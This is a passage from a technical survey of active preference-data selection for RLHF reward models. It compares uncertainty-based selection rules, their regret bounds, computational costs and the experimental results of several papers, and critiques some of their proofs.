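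Li and colleagues found a smaller effect on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B-Instruct features. Each method picked 6,400 pairs, and the accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Estimator | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| One-pass | 69.0% | 70.4% |

With maximum likelihood, the 0.3-point difference is within the variation between runs. The 1.5-point gain with the one-pass estimator is more convincing. The reported accuracy with 6,400 chosen labels was about the same as with 30,000 random ones, but 6,400 random labels already came within a point or two of that accuracy. Most of the saving in labels is therefore due to how slowly accuracy rises as labels are added.

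### Asking only when uncertainty is high

APO assumes that the developer can choose the prompts. In a running service, users choose them, and the developer can only decide whether to ask for a comparison. Ji, He and Gu (2024) analyze this case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*.

For each prompt, their algorithm draws one response at random as a baseline. It then picks the response with the highest optimistic gap over the baseline, which is the estimated gap plus β times the local norm difference. It asks for a comparison if that pair's V score exceeds a threshold Γ, and otherwise uses the picked response without asking.

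Every question with a score above Γ adds at least Γ² to the sum that the elliptical potential lemma bounds (if Γ is at most 1). The number of questions n must therefore satisfy

nΓ² ≤ 2d log(1 + nℓ²/(dλ)),

so n is of order d/Γ², up to a logarithm, however many prompts arrive.

To choose Γ, Ji and colleagues assume that every response other than the best is worse by at least some Δ > 0. The optimistic response falls short of the best one by at most 2β times its score. If 2βΓ < Δ, this shortfall is less than Δ whenever the system doesn't ask, so the optimistic response must be the best one. All the regret (the total reward lost compared with always giving the best response) then comes from the rounds with questions. Their Theorem 5.1 gives regret of order d²/Δ with order d²/Δ² questions. Both omit a factor of κ², which arises because β is proportional to κ.

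The proof has a gap. After the printed algorithm decides to ask for a comparison, it redraws the first response from the current policy, so the pair that people see may have a score below Γ. The proof's count of comparisons then doesn't follow. Asking about the original pair would fix this, and the same argument would still bound the regret.

The assumption about Δ is a bigger obstacle for language models, because a prompt usually has many responses that are nearly as good as the best. Even with Δ = 1, d = 4,096 and κ = 172, the expression κ²d²/Δ² is about 500 billion. The developer must also know Δ to set Γ, or search for a good value.

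The practical version, ADPO, doesn't use the local norm at all. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. ADPO asks people only when the predicted reward gap is small, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. (The printed formula has the inequality the other way round, but raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of questions from 16,000 to 43,000, which fits asking below the threshold.)

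Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, ADPO averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks using 32,000 labels, while ordinary DPO averaged 58.7 using 62,000. ADPO's higher score comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. On the other five, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0. When Ji and colleagues dropped the predicted labels and trained only on people's answers, the average fell to about 58.5, and training used 38,000 to 43,000 labels. So the predicted labels contribute at least as much to the saving in labels as the choice of questions does.

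A small predicted gap is also a poor measure of ignorance. If people split evenly on a pair, the predicted gap stays near zero no matter how many people answer. ADPO would then keep selecting similar pairs, even though the local norm difference would fall with each answer.

### A second policy that explores

Xiong and colleagues choose a policy to compare against rather than individual pairs. In each round, the main agent is the policy that maximizes the fitted reward minus the KL penalty. A second policy, the enhancer, maximizes ‖φ(π) − φ(main agent)‖_{V⁻¹} among the policies that could still be best. For each prompt in a batch, people then compare one response from each policy. If both responses came from the main agent, and it favored detail but never used humor, the comparisons would give no information about humor.

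The main agent's gap is at most β‖φ(π*) − φ(main agent)‖_{V⁻¹}, and the best policy π* is one of the enhancer's candidates, so the gap is at most β times the enhancer's uncertainty. After about d rounds, at least one round's uncertainty must be low, for the same reason as before, and larger batches make it lower. Their Theorem 3 implies that, up to logarithms, about κ²d²/ε² total comparisons are enough for the main agent to come within ε of the best policy in some round. Equivalently, the gap after T comparisons is of order κd/√T. The factor is κ instead of √κ because the radius is the one for V.

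Searching over all policies for the most uncertain one isn't practical. In their implementation, Xiong and colleagues use variants of the main agent as the enhancer, so their experiments test repeated data collection more than they test this rule.

### Keeping only responses that could be best

When users see both responses, each comparison requires a label and may also expose them to a bad response. Li and colleagues therefore measure regret by the average reward of the two responses. Ji and colleagues count only one response, so the other, the baseline, can be arbitrarily bad without affecting the regret.

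The deployment rule of Li and colleagues first drops every response that is worse than some other response with confidence. It keeps a response only if, against each alternative, the response's estimated gap plus β times the local norm difference is at least zero. It then picks the most uncertain pair from the remaining responses.

In the detail and humor example with V, fitted weights 1.0 and 1.3, and β = 2, suppose there are four candidate responses: a baseline, one with an extra unit of detail, one with an extra unit of humor, and one with a unit less humor. The baseline scores an estimated 1.0 below the detailed response, with a possible error of at most 0.2, so we eliminate it. We also eliminate the less humorous response, which scores 2.3 below the detailed one with a possible error of 1.02. The detailed response scores only 0.3 below the humorous one, also with a possible error of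 1.02, so we keep both and ask the user to compare them.

The basic rule would instead compare the humorous response with the dull one, a pair that scores 1.0 because the two differ by two units of humor. This comparison would give only slightly more information. At the estimated gap of 2.6, it would add 0.26 to the humor entry of H, while comparing the detailed and humorous responses adds 0.24 and shows the user two good answers.

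Theorem 3 of Li and colleagues bounds the total regret over T rounds by order d√(κT). Per round, the bound is of order d√(κ/T), the same as when the developer can ask for any comparison. In a test that fed UltraFeedback to the system in 20 chunks, their rule led to higher reward than showing random responses, the two best, or the best and the worst.

| Method | What it chooses | What the bound limits | Order of the bound |
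|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | the prompt and both responses | gap at the worst prompt after T labels | d√(κ/T) |
| Li and colleagues, training | the prompt and both responses | average gap after T labels | d√(κ/T) |
| Xiong and colleagues | a second policy | average gap, with KL penalty, after T labels | κd/√T |
| Ji and colleagues | whether to ask | total regret, for any number of rounds | κ²d²/Δ, using κ²d²/Δ² labels |
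| Li and colleagues, deployment | a pair among the responses that could be best | total regret over T rounds | d√(κT) |

These rates omit logarithms, constants and the dependence on the cap B. Even so, with d = 4,096 and κ = 172, d√(κ/T) falls below 1 only after about 2.9 billion labels.

### When the most uncertain pair is a poor question

The local norm difference measures how uncertain a reward gap is. A useful comparison also needs an outcome that is hard to predict, and using H doesn't guarantee this. H gives less weight to past comparisons whose outcomes were nearly certain, but the score √(zᵀH⁻¹z) doesn't discount a new comparison in the same way.

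In the running example, if the true gap is 5 for detail and 0 for humor, the H scores are 0.78 for detail and 0.76 for humor, so the rule selects a detail question. People prefer the detailed response 99.3% of the time, so the answer lowers the detail score by only about 0.0015. The rule would select 14 more detail questions before the first humor question, even though a single humor answer lowers the humor score by 0.05. V works better here because it picks humor first.

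But V favors overly extreme pairs. Suppose two responses differ by c units of a feature with weight θ. Comparing them adds c²σ′(cθ) to H. This amount is small when c is small, because the responses barely differ, and when c is large, because the answer is almost certain. It is largest when the gap cθ is about 2.4, where people pick the better response 92% of the time. At a gap of 6, it is a fifth as large, but the V score is 2.5 times as high.

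A simple correction is to weight the squared H score by σ′(zᵀθ̂). If we hold the earlier weights fixed, a new comparison multiplies det(H) by 1 + σ′(zᵀθ̂)·zᵀH⁻¹z, so the corrected rule picks the question that increases the determinant most. Statisticians call this D-optimal design. In the example, a detail question multiplies the determinant by 1.004 and a humor question by 1.14.

In *Reviving the Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this idea to the last layer of a neural reward model. They compared eight scoring rules on two datasets, using features from three language models, and the rules based on this kind of information performed well and consistently. They conclude that comparisons should cover the feature space and have moderate reward differences, which agrees with the calculation above. Comparing responses to different prompts also made labels more useful in their experiments.

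Even the corrected rule doesn't account for whether the result of a comparison could change the policy. Garbled responses may have features that nobody has compared, so pairs of them score highly, but learning which kind of garbling people dislike more wouldn't help improve the policy. The deployment rule of Li and colleagues drops such responses once the estimates are good enough to rule them out.

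### A large comparison of selection rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules on about 60,000 prompts. Thirty language models of very different sizes answered each prompt, and each rule picked two of the answers to compare. A large language model scored both from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average won. The researchers measured each answer's uncertainty by the spread of its scores from 20 small networks trained on fixed features, rather than by the local norm.

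InfoMax is the closest to the maximum-uncertainty rule. It picks the pair with the widest interval for the probability that one response wins. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again to pick the second, so it tends to compare two strong responses. Two newer rules look for large quality gaps. DRTS picks the response with the highest score in one draw and the response with the lowest in another, and DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap possible within the intervals.

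They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The last two columns give the improvement over the starting model on four general benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Rule | Mean quality of preferred answer | Mean quality of rejected answer | Gain with DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
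| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By this standard, InfoMax is no better than random selection for reward models and clearly worse with DPO. It mostly picked answers from small, old models, whose quality is erratic and therefore uncertain. This is a milder form of the garbled-response problem. DTS fails because its two answers are too similar in quality to teach the model much. The deployment rule of Li and colleagues also compares responses that could both be best, so the data it collects may be weak for DPO too.

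The gap-seeking rules did best with DPO, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Over five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged gains of 0.114 and 0.101 with DPO, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The evidence is weaker for reward models, where their gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection. The researchers had tuned the rules on the same benchmarks they report, which may partly explain why the figures in the table are higher.

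A large benefit from lopsided pairs seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, where a gap of 6 gives little information. One likely reason is that the calculation concerns estimating θ precisely, whereas DPO trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, so it matters how good the preferred answer is and how clearly worse the rejected one is. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that labels are partly random, but here the judge always picks the answer with the higher average score. Random pairs did much better with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, than with DPO, though only in large datasets.

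The experiment is therefore only an indirect test of the local norm. InfoMax adds the separate uncertainties of the two responses, which can overstate the uncertainty of their difference. Every prompt also got exactly one comparison, so the experiment doesn't test the choice of prompts, which is where random sampling fails in the example from Das and colleagues.

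## The cost of the exact calculation when the features are fixed

Pessimism and the selection rules both require V or H, and many local norm differences computed from it. When the features are fixed, this takes little computation. The Llama-3-8B-Instruct features of Li and colleagues have d = 4,096, so V has d² = 16.8 million entries and takes up about 67 MB as 32-bit numbers. A matrix over all 8 billion of the model's parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Deciding which pairs to score and what value of β to use is harder than the calculation.

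### Computing and updating the score

Software normally factors V as LLᵀ, where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal, instead of inverting V directly. This Cholesky factorization takes about d³/3 = 2.3 × 10¹⁰ additions and multiplications, or a quarter of a second on a processor that performs 10¹¹ operations per second. For each pair, the software then solves Lw = z, which takes about d² operations, or 17 million. The score is the ordinary length of w, because wᵀw = zᵀV⁻¹z.

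A new comparison doesn't require a new factorization. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

(V + zzᵀ)⁻¹ = V⁻¹ − uuᵀ/(1 + zᵀu), with u = V⁻¹z.

Computing u and uuᵀ takes d² multiplications each, about 34 million in total. Counting additions too, this is about 340 times less work than a factorization. In the example with detail and humor, V⁻¹ has 0.01 and 0.25 on its diagonal. One more humor comparison has z = (0, 1), which gives u = (0, 0.25), so the formula subtracts 0.0625/1.25 = 0.05 from the humor entry. That leaves 0.20, or 1/5, which is correct because the humor entry of V is now 5. Rounding errors build up over many updates, so it makes sense to recompute the inverse from V occasionally.

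The same vector u updates every other score. If another pair has feature difference q, its squared score falls by (qᵀu)²/(1 + zᵀu). Computing this decrease takes about d multiplications. For a pool of 60,000 pairs, each update takes about 280 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop. It is therefore practical to update V after every pick, which keeps near-duplicates out of a batch.

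| Calculation with d = 4,096 | Additions and multiplications |
|---|---|
| Score of one pair, after factorization | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Sherman–Morrison update | 6.7 × 10⁷ |
| Gradient of the likelihood for 60,000 comparisons | 9.8 × 10⁸ |
| Factorization | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Summing V or H over 60,000 comparisons | 2.0 × 10¹² |
| Features of one 500-token prompt and response | 8 × 10¹² |

The last row assumes a language model with 8 billion parameters, which performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Computing the features of a single response therefore takes about four times as much computation as summing H over the whole dataset. Das and colleagues point out that developers can compute the feature differences once and store them. The differences for 60,000 comparisons take up about 1 GB.

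Because this is so cheap, several methods use only the last layer, including the selection rules of Shen, Sun and Ton.

### Keeping H up to date

The Sherman–Morrison formula works for V because the old terms in the sum never change. In H, a new estimate of θ changes every term, so the developer has to recompute the whole sum. For 60,000 comparisons, this takes 60,000 × 16.8 million, or about 10¹², multiplications.

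A data-center GPU can perform about 10¹³ multiplications per second, so one rebuild takes about a tenth of a second. Rebuilding H after every answer, from the first to the 60,000th, would take 3 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, or nearly an hour. Rebuilding it after every thousand answers would take a few seconds in total. It is therefore practical to compute the exact H if the developer stores the features and collects labels in batches.

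Das and colleagues avoid rebuilding by dropping the weights and using V. As they say, this doesn't affect their theorem, but only because the proof already replaces H with V/κ, which gives every comparison the smallest weight the model allows. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the weights are unimportant in practice.

Dropping the weights amounts to assuming that every comparison was between evenly matched responses. At θ = 0 every weight is 1/4, so H = λI + ¼Σzᵢzᵢᵀ, which gives the same ranking of pairs as V with λ replaced by 4λ. If all reward gaps were about the same size, the weights would be nearly equal and dropping them would hardly change the ranking.

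The ranking changes when the gaps are much larger in some directions than in others. In the running example, the maximum-uncertainty rule with V picks 96 humor questions before its first detail question. With H, whose diagonal entries are 2.75 and 1.75, each humor answer adds 0.25 to the humor entry, so the rule picks only 4 humor questions before the first detail question.

Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose. The developer doesn't need the exact size of the detail gap to know that people like detail, so 96 humor questions may be the better use of labels. But V is a poor choice for error bars because its scores are too small.

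### Refitting after every answer

Recomputing H also requires a new estimate of θ. The maximum likelihood estimate has no closed-form formula, so software finds it by making repeated passes over the data. Li and colleagues put the number of passes at order log t after t comparisons, enough to keep numerical error from dominating statistical error. Each pass covers all t comparisons, so one round takes time of order t log t, and T rounds take order T² log T.

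With stored features, refitting after every answer is feasible for the datasets in these experiments. One pass over 60,000 comparisons takes about 10⁹ operations. With 11 passes per round (the natural logarithm of 60,000 is about 11), all the refits together take about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the work of rebuilding H every time. Starting each fit from the previous estimate would reduce the total further.

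This quadratic growth becomes a problem for a service that collects comparisons indefinitely. With 60 million comparisons, refitting after every answer would take over a million times as long, and the stored feature differences would fill about a terabyte. If the features aren't stored, refitting also takes a lot of compute, because each pass runs the language model on all the text again.

### Searching for the most uncertain pair

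The pool in the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues had about 60,000 prompts with 30 responses each. Each prompt gives 30 × 29/2 = 435 pairs, or about 26 million in total. Scoring each pair separately would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Solving Lw = φ once for each response takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations, or a few seconds on a GPU, and the score of a pair is then the ordinary distance between its two solutions.

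Computing the features takes much longer. For 1.8 million responses, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which take about 40 hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Other language models also have to write the responses first.

Even then, the search covers only the responses in the pool. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. If every feature difference of length 1 were possible, the most uncertain one would be easy to find: the eigenvector of V with the smallest eigenvalue. But the developer would still need two sensible responses whose features differ in that direction, and linear algebra doesn't help find them.

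*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper with the one-pass estimator, describes choosing questions by the local norm as computationally prohibitive in practice. It proposes instead that the current model write several responses to a prompt and that people compare the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.

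This substitute takes little extra computation, but it doesn't measure uncertainty. The estimated gap θ̂ᵀz doesn't involve V or H, so it needn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. With fitted weights of 1.0 for detail and 1.3 for humor, and the four candidate responses from the deployment example, the substitute would compare the humorous response with the dull one, even after thousands of humor comparisons, as long as the estimated weights stayed about the same. In the deployment test from the paper's first version, this best-against-worst rule did worse than the local-norm rule.

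### Estimating a policy's average features

Pessimism with the average penalty requires the policy's average feature vector φ(π), which a developer can't compute exactly but can estimate well by sampling. For each of m prompts, the developer can draw one response from π and one from the reference policy, then average the m feature differences. In the V⁻¹ norm, the root-mean-square error of this average is at most the root-mean-square score of the individual differences divided by √m, which is about 3% of a typical pair's score for m = 1,000.

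The average changes whenever the policy changes, so the developer has to keep sampling during training. Write w = φ(π) − v for the current average difference. The weights in the confidence ellipsoid that make the current policy look worst are θ̂ − βV⁻¹w/‖w‖_{V⁻¹}. A developer can score responses with these weights, improve the policy a little, draw new samples and recompute the weights. This works even though no fixed score for each response reproduces the average penalty. Reinforcement learning already generates new responses at every step, so the method adds little computation.

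In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues take a related approach, estimating uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer features alone. They use this estimate in distributionally robust optimization, which means training for the worst case within a set of plausible rewards.

### Setting β and λ

More computation would not determine β, because the proofs give only its order or values too large to use. In practice it is a free scaling factor, as in *RewardUQ*. Das and colleagues also treat λ as a tuning parameter in practice, although their proof sets it to 1/(4S²(2 + 2S)²), where S bounds the length of θ. With S = 1, this is 1/64, while the proof by Li and colleagues requires 1.1 million. These values differ by a factor of over 70 million, although both proofs give the same rate for actively chosen comparisons.

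Choosing the pair with the largest score doesn't require β, because β multiplies every score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Pessimism does require β, as does any rule that drops responses once they are worse with high confidence. A developer could raise β until the predicted bounds contain the choice frequencies in held-out comparisons. But this tests β only on the kind of responses people have already compared, and a trained policy may produce quite different ones, so the probability stated in the theorem doesn't apply to a tuned β.

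### The one-pass estimator

Li and colleagues avoid both repeating the fit and rebuilding H. They use Faury and colleagues' observation that the total loss on past comparisons is close to a quadratic function, so the current estimate and a matrix can replace all the old data.

The algorithm starts with θ = 0 and H = λI. When a labeler compares two responses with feature difference z, let y be 1 if the labeler picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The update has five steps:

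1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the new comparison, g = (σ(zᵀθ) − y)z.
2. Form a temporary matrix that includes the new comparison's curvature, H̃ = H + ησ′(zᵀθ)zzᵀ, where η is the step size.
3. Move the estimate to θ′ = θ − ηH̃⁻¹g.
4. If θ′ is longer than B, replace it with the nearest vector of length at most B, measuring distance in the H̃ norm.
5. Take the result as the new θ, add σ′(zᵀθ)zzᵀ to H using this new θ, and discard the comparison.

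Step 3 minimizes a quadratic approximation to the new comparison's loss plus (1/2η) times the squared distance from the old estimate in the H norm. Because this objective is quadratic, Li and colleagues can compute its minimizer with a formula. Dropping the curvature of the new loss would also give a formula, but the estimate would be less accurate. Faury and colleagues' method keeps the exact loss, so it needs about log t iterations at comparison t.

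In the running example, suppose H has 2.75 and 1.75 on its diagonal, the current estimate is (4, 0) and η = 1. A labeler then picks the funnier of two responses that differ by one unit of humor. The predicted probability of this choice was 0.5, so g = (0, −0.5). The humor entry of H̃ is 1.75 + 0.25 = 2, and the humor weight rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25. With the exact loss for this comparison, the increase would have been 0.2502. At a humor weight of 0.25, the new comparison adds 0.246 to the humor entry of H.

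The approximation gets worse over many updates, because each comparison keeps the weight it had when it arrived. Suppose the only data are 99 comparisons, all won by the more detailed response, with λ = 1 and η = 1. The first few arrive when the estimated gap is still small, so each adds more than 0.2 to H, although it would add much less at the final estimate. The one-pass estimate ends at about 2.9, while fitting all the data together with the same λ gives 3.35. The one-pass H score is about 0.33 and the exact one is 0.49, so the one-pass method understates the uncertainty by about a third.

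The proof instead sets η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 and uses a very large λ. With B = 4, L = 1 and two features, η is 5.3 and λ is about 3,800. The funnier-response answer would then move the humor weight by only about 0.0007. Li and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.001 for every method in their experiments, so the experiments don't test the settings used in the proof.

### Avoiding the full matrix

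Each one-pass update adds a single term to H, so the Sherman–Morrison formula gives both H̃⁻¹g and the new H⁻¹ with about 2d² multiplications. Step 4 takes more work, but only when the estimate reaches the length limit. The work per update doesn't grow with the number of past comparisons. For 60,000 comparisons, the total is about 2 × 10¹² multiplications, the same as building H twice.

For larger models, the later version of the paper reduces the computation from order d² to order d by using Hessian-vector products, conjugate gradients and damping. A Hessian-vector product is Hp for a chosen vector p, computed without forming H. In the linear model, each comparison contributes σ′(zᵢᵀθ)(zᵢᵀp)zᵢ, which takes about 2d multiplications instead of d². For a neural network, software computes the same product by differentiating the gradient in the direction p.

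The conjugate gradient method then solves H̃u = g by improving u one direction at a time, using one Hessian-vector product per step. If H̃ is a multiple of the identity plus terms from 8 comparisons, the method reaches the exact answer in at most 9 steps. Damping adds a multiple of the identity to the Hessian, which keeps the steps stable.

This version loses information, though. Multiplying by the full H requires either the stored matrix or every past comparison. A calculation of order d can use neither, so it has to replace most of the record of past comparisons with something simpler. Damping in particular adds the same curvature in every direction, but the local norm is meant to distinguish between directions.

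Memory limits didn't make this sacrifice necessary at d = 4,096. The full matrix takes up 67 MB, and Li and colleagues used four A800 GPUs with 80 GB each.

### Accuracy and training time

Li and colleagues also measured training time in the UltraFeedback experiment, where each method trained on 6,400 comparisons in batches of 8, for 800 updates.

| Estimator | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy | Time in seconds |
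|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | random | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 ± 47 |
| Maximum likelihood | active | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 ± 52 |
| One-pass | random | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 ± 31 |
| One-pass | active | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 ± 36 |

The one-pass estimator was 3.3 times as fast as maximum likelihood, and the choice of comparisons made almost no difference to the time. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to maximum likelihood having to reprocess earlier comparisons. If the features were fixed, storing them would have removed most of this extra time, since one pass over 6,400 stored feature differences takes only about 10⁸ operations. The 3.3-fold speedup therefore depends on how they implemented maximum likelihood. It also differs from the speedup in the theory. Reprocessing all earlier batches after each of the 800 updates would mean processing about 400 times as many comparisons,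 so the maximum likelihood runs probably did much less than a full refit each time.

The method with both changes was 0.92 points more accurate than maximum likelihood with random comparisons. Switching to the one-pass estimator alone lowered accuracy by 0.54 points. Adding active selection to that estimator then raised it by 1.46 points, or about 29 of the roughly 2,000 test comparisons, so this second step produced all of the overall gain. If the error ranges are standard deviations across the five runs, the gain from selection is about five standard errors, while the loss from the estimator is only about 1.5.

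Li and colleagues credit the gain partly to the local norm, which they say better captures the uncertainty in different directions. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because no run combined the one-pass estimator with a different active rule. It's also unclear how the selection worked. Selection added only 33 seconds, but these four GPUs would take about 13 minutes, even at full speed, to compute the features of all 60,000 pairs. Either the timings leave out that step or the rule searched only part of the pool. If the selection used a substitute like the one in the later version, the 1.46 points aren't evidence for the local norm.

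The later version reports the same Llama results and adds a test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In that test, the one-pass estimator with active selection reached 67.11% accuracy, slightly below the 67.36% for maximum likelihood with random comparisons. The accuracy gain may therefore be specific to the Llama experiment.

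## Reward models whose features are learned

Storing features and updating V with little computation both require a fixed φ. But developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so φ changes with every training step. √(zᵀV⁻¹z) can still be computed, but V was built from features that φ no longer produces, and the proofs no longer apply.

### What changes when the network trains

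Suppose a very small network has two inputs, a response's accuracy a and its confidence of tone c. The network combines them into a single feature, φ = w₁a + w₂c, and outputs the score θφ. All three weights start at 1. Labelers have made 99 comparisons, each between two equally accurate responses that differ by one unit of confidence. Each comparison has z = 1, so V is 100 with λ = 1. A new pair that differs by one unit of accuracy also has z = 1, so its local norm difference is 0.10.

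Further training then lowers w₂ to 0.1, because people care little about confidence. The 99 old comparisons now have z = 0.1, so V should be 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, and the new pair should score 0.71. A developer who kept the old V would understate the uncertainty by a factor of seven. The Sherman–Morrison formula can't fix this, because it adds one new term to V, and every old term has changed.

Rebuilding V means running every past comparison through the network again. For 60,000 comparisons and an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or nearly three hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Doing it after each of 800 updates would take about three months. This delay is mainly a problem when choosing which comparisons to label, because the reward model keeps changing as labels arrive. In the offline setting, a developer can finish training the reward model and compute V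 once, before policy training starts.

Even then, the guarantee doesn't carry over. V doesn't depend on the labels when the features are fixed, but here the labels were used to learn w₁ and w₂, so they affect every zᵢ and therefore V. The concentration step in the proof requires the noise in each label to have mean zero given the feature differences, which is generally false when the same labels were used to learn the features.

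The reward is also no longer linear in the weights. A network's score is approximately linear near the current weights, with a slope given by its gradient, but the approximation gets worse farther away. In the small network, a response with a = 1 and c = 0 has score θw₁. If θ and w₁ both rise from 1 to 1.1, the score rises to 1.21, and the linear approximation gives 1.20. If both rise to 2, the score is 4 and the approximation gives 3.

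Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that pessimistic MLE "may not be directly implementable" when the reward is a neural network, and Xiong and colleagues say much the same about their uncertainty term. Zhu and colleagues list alternative heuristics from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning, and interpret InstructGPT's penalty for leaving the starting policy as a rough form of pessimism. To keep the formula itself, researchers take the feature vector either from the last layer of a frozen network or from the gradient of the score.

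### Freezing the network after training

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), the preprint of their robust-optimization paper, Zhang, Ton and colleagues train the reward model as usual and then treat its last-layer features as fixed. They argue that pretraining on large amounts of text has already produced good features, so the unreliable part is the final weight vector, which depends entirely on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer on cleaner data made networks rely less on misleading cues.

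Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|true reward − estimated reward| ≤ b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ) + constant,

where M is λI plus the sum of φφᵀ over all responses in the dataset, preferred and rejected alike. It assumes an infinitely wide network. In that limit, under suitable scaling, the weights barely move during training and the network behaves like a linear model.

M is built from single feature vectors and V from feature differences, which makes using M in place of V a serious problem. Suppose one feature is 1 for responses in English and 0 for all others, and every response in 1,000 training pairs is in English. With λ = 1, the entry of M for this feature is 2,001. The entry of V stays at 1 because the two responses in a pair never differ in this feature, so the comparisons give no information about its weight. For a new pair in which only one response is in English,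 the difference in this feature has length 0.02 under M⁻¹ and 1 under V⁻¹. A penalty based on M would therefore be almost zero for a policy that drifted into another language.

The proof fails for the same reason. It uses an inequality from a setting where each item gets its own label, so every item adds to the curvature of the likelihood. When people only make comparisons, the curvature comes from the differences between the compared items, and no positive multiple of M bounds it from below in the English direction.

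The constant is a problem too. It bounds the error that comes from the features themselves, and Zhang and colleagues drop it because it is the same for every response. But the error itself can vary widely between responses, so dropping the constant removes the part of the uncertainty that learned features introduce.

The estimate may still be useful in practice. To test it, Zhang and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model label comparisons, flipped 30% of the labels, and fitted a 7-billion-parameter reward model to them. They then trained a policy with no KL penalty, which makes over-optimization as severe as possible. On both a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, the estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the fitted and gold scores widened. But the uncertainty and the gap both tend to rise as the policy moves away from its starting point, so almost any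 measure of distance from the training data might show the same correlation.

### Policy training with last-layer uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues used the estimate in two ways. The first method subtracts each response's uncertainty from its score. The second, AdvPO, finds the weights in the confidence ellipsoid that give the policy the lowest average score relative to a set of reference responses, then trains the policy against those weights. The resulting penalty is the average penalty from the offline setting, with M in place of V and the reference responses serving as v.

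The experiments used LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, so they are mostly of historical interest now. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarization prompts. Most of the rest are ties.

| Method | Opponent | Dialogue, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
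|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty | ordinary PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Per-response penalty | penalty from three 3-billion-parameter models | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO | ordinary PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

On dialogue, the per-response penalty beat ordinary PPO by 67 wins to 54, which could easily be chance, but its advantage on summaries is more convincing. AdvPO's large lead there seems to come mostly from the reference responses, since the lead falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets them. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, while for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising, so some of the gain may come from stopping earlier.

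Zhang and colleagues also chose the size of the confidence set by tuning. They tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15 and kept the value that stabilized the uncertainty and gave the highest validation reward. The theorem's confidence level therefore doesn't apply to the set they used.

### A Laplace approximation on the last layer

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* uses H instead, through the Laplace approximation. Cercola and colleagues don't compute H for the whole network because that would require a pass over a dataset that keeps growing, the size of H is quadratic in the number of parameters, and H may be indefinite, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions. An indefinite H can make zᵀH⁻¹z negative, which leaves the standard deviation undefined. For the last layer alone, H is λI plus a sum of positively weighted zzᵀ terms, so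 zᵀH⁻¹z can't be negative.

Hahami and colleagues list two practical options in 2026, ensembles and Bayesian last layers of this general type. They find the last layer especially interesting because its posterior is normal, as their variance penalty assumes.

Cercola and colleagues describe the network below the last layer as frozen, but in their language-model experiment they also trained its last two layers, about 6 million parameters. Their H covers about 512 of these. The others changed after every 200 comparisons, and the posterior treats each set of new values as if it were exact.

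That experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another reward model supplied the labels. For each prompt, the method picks the first response as double Thompson sampling does. It then picks a rival using a weighted mix of how strong the rival is and how uncertain the predicted outcome is.

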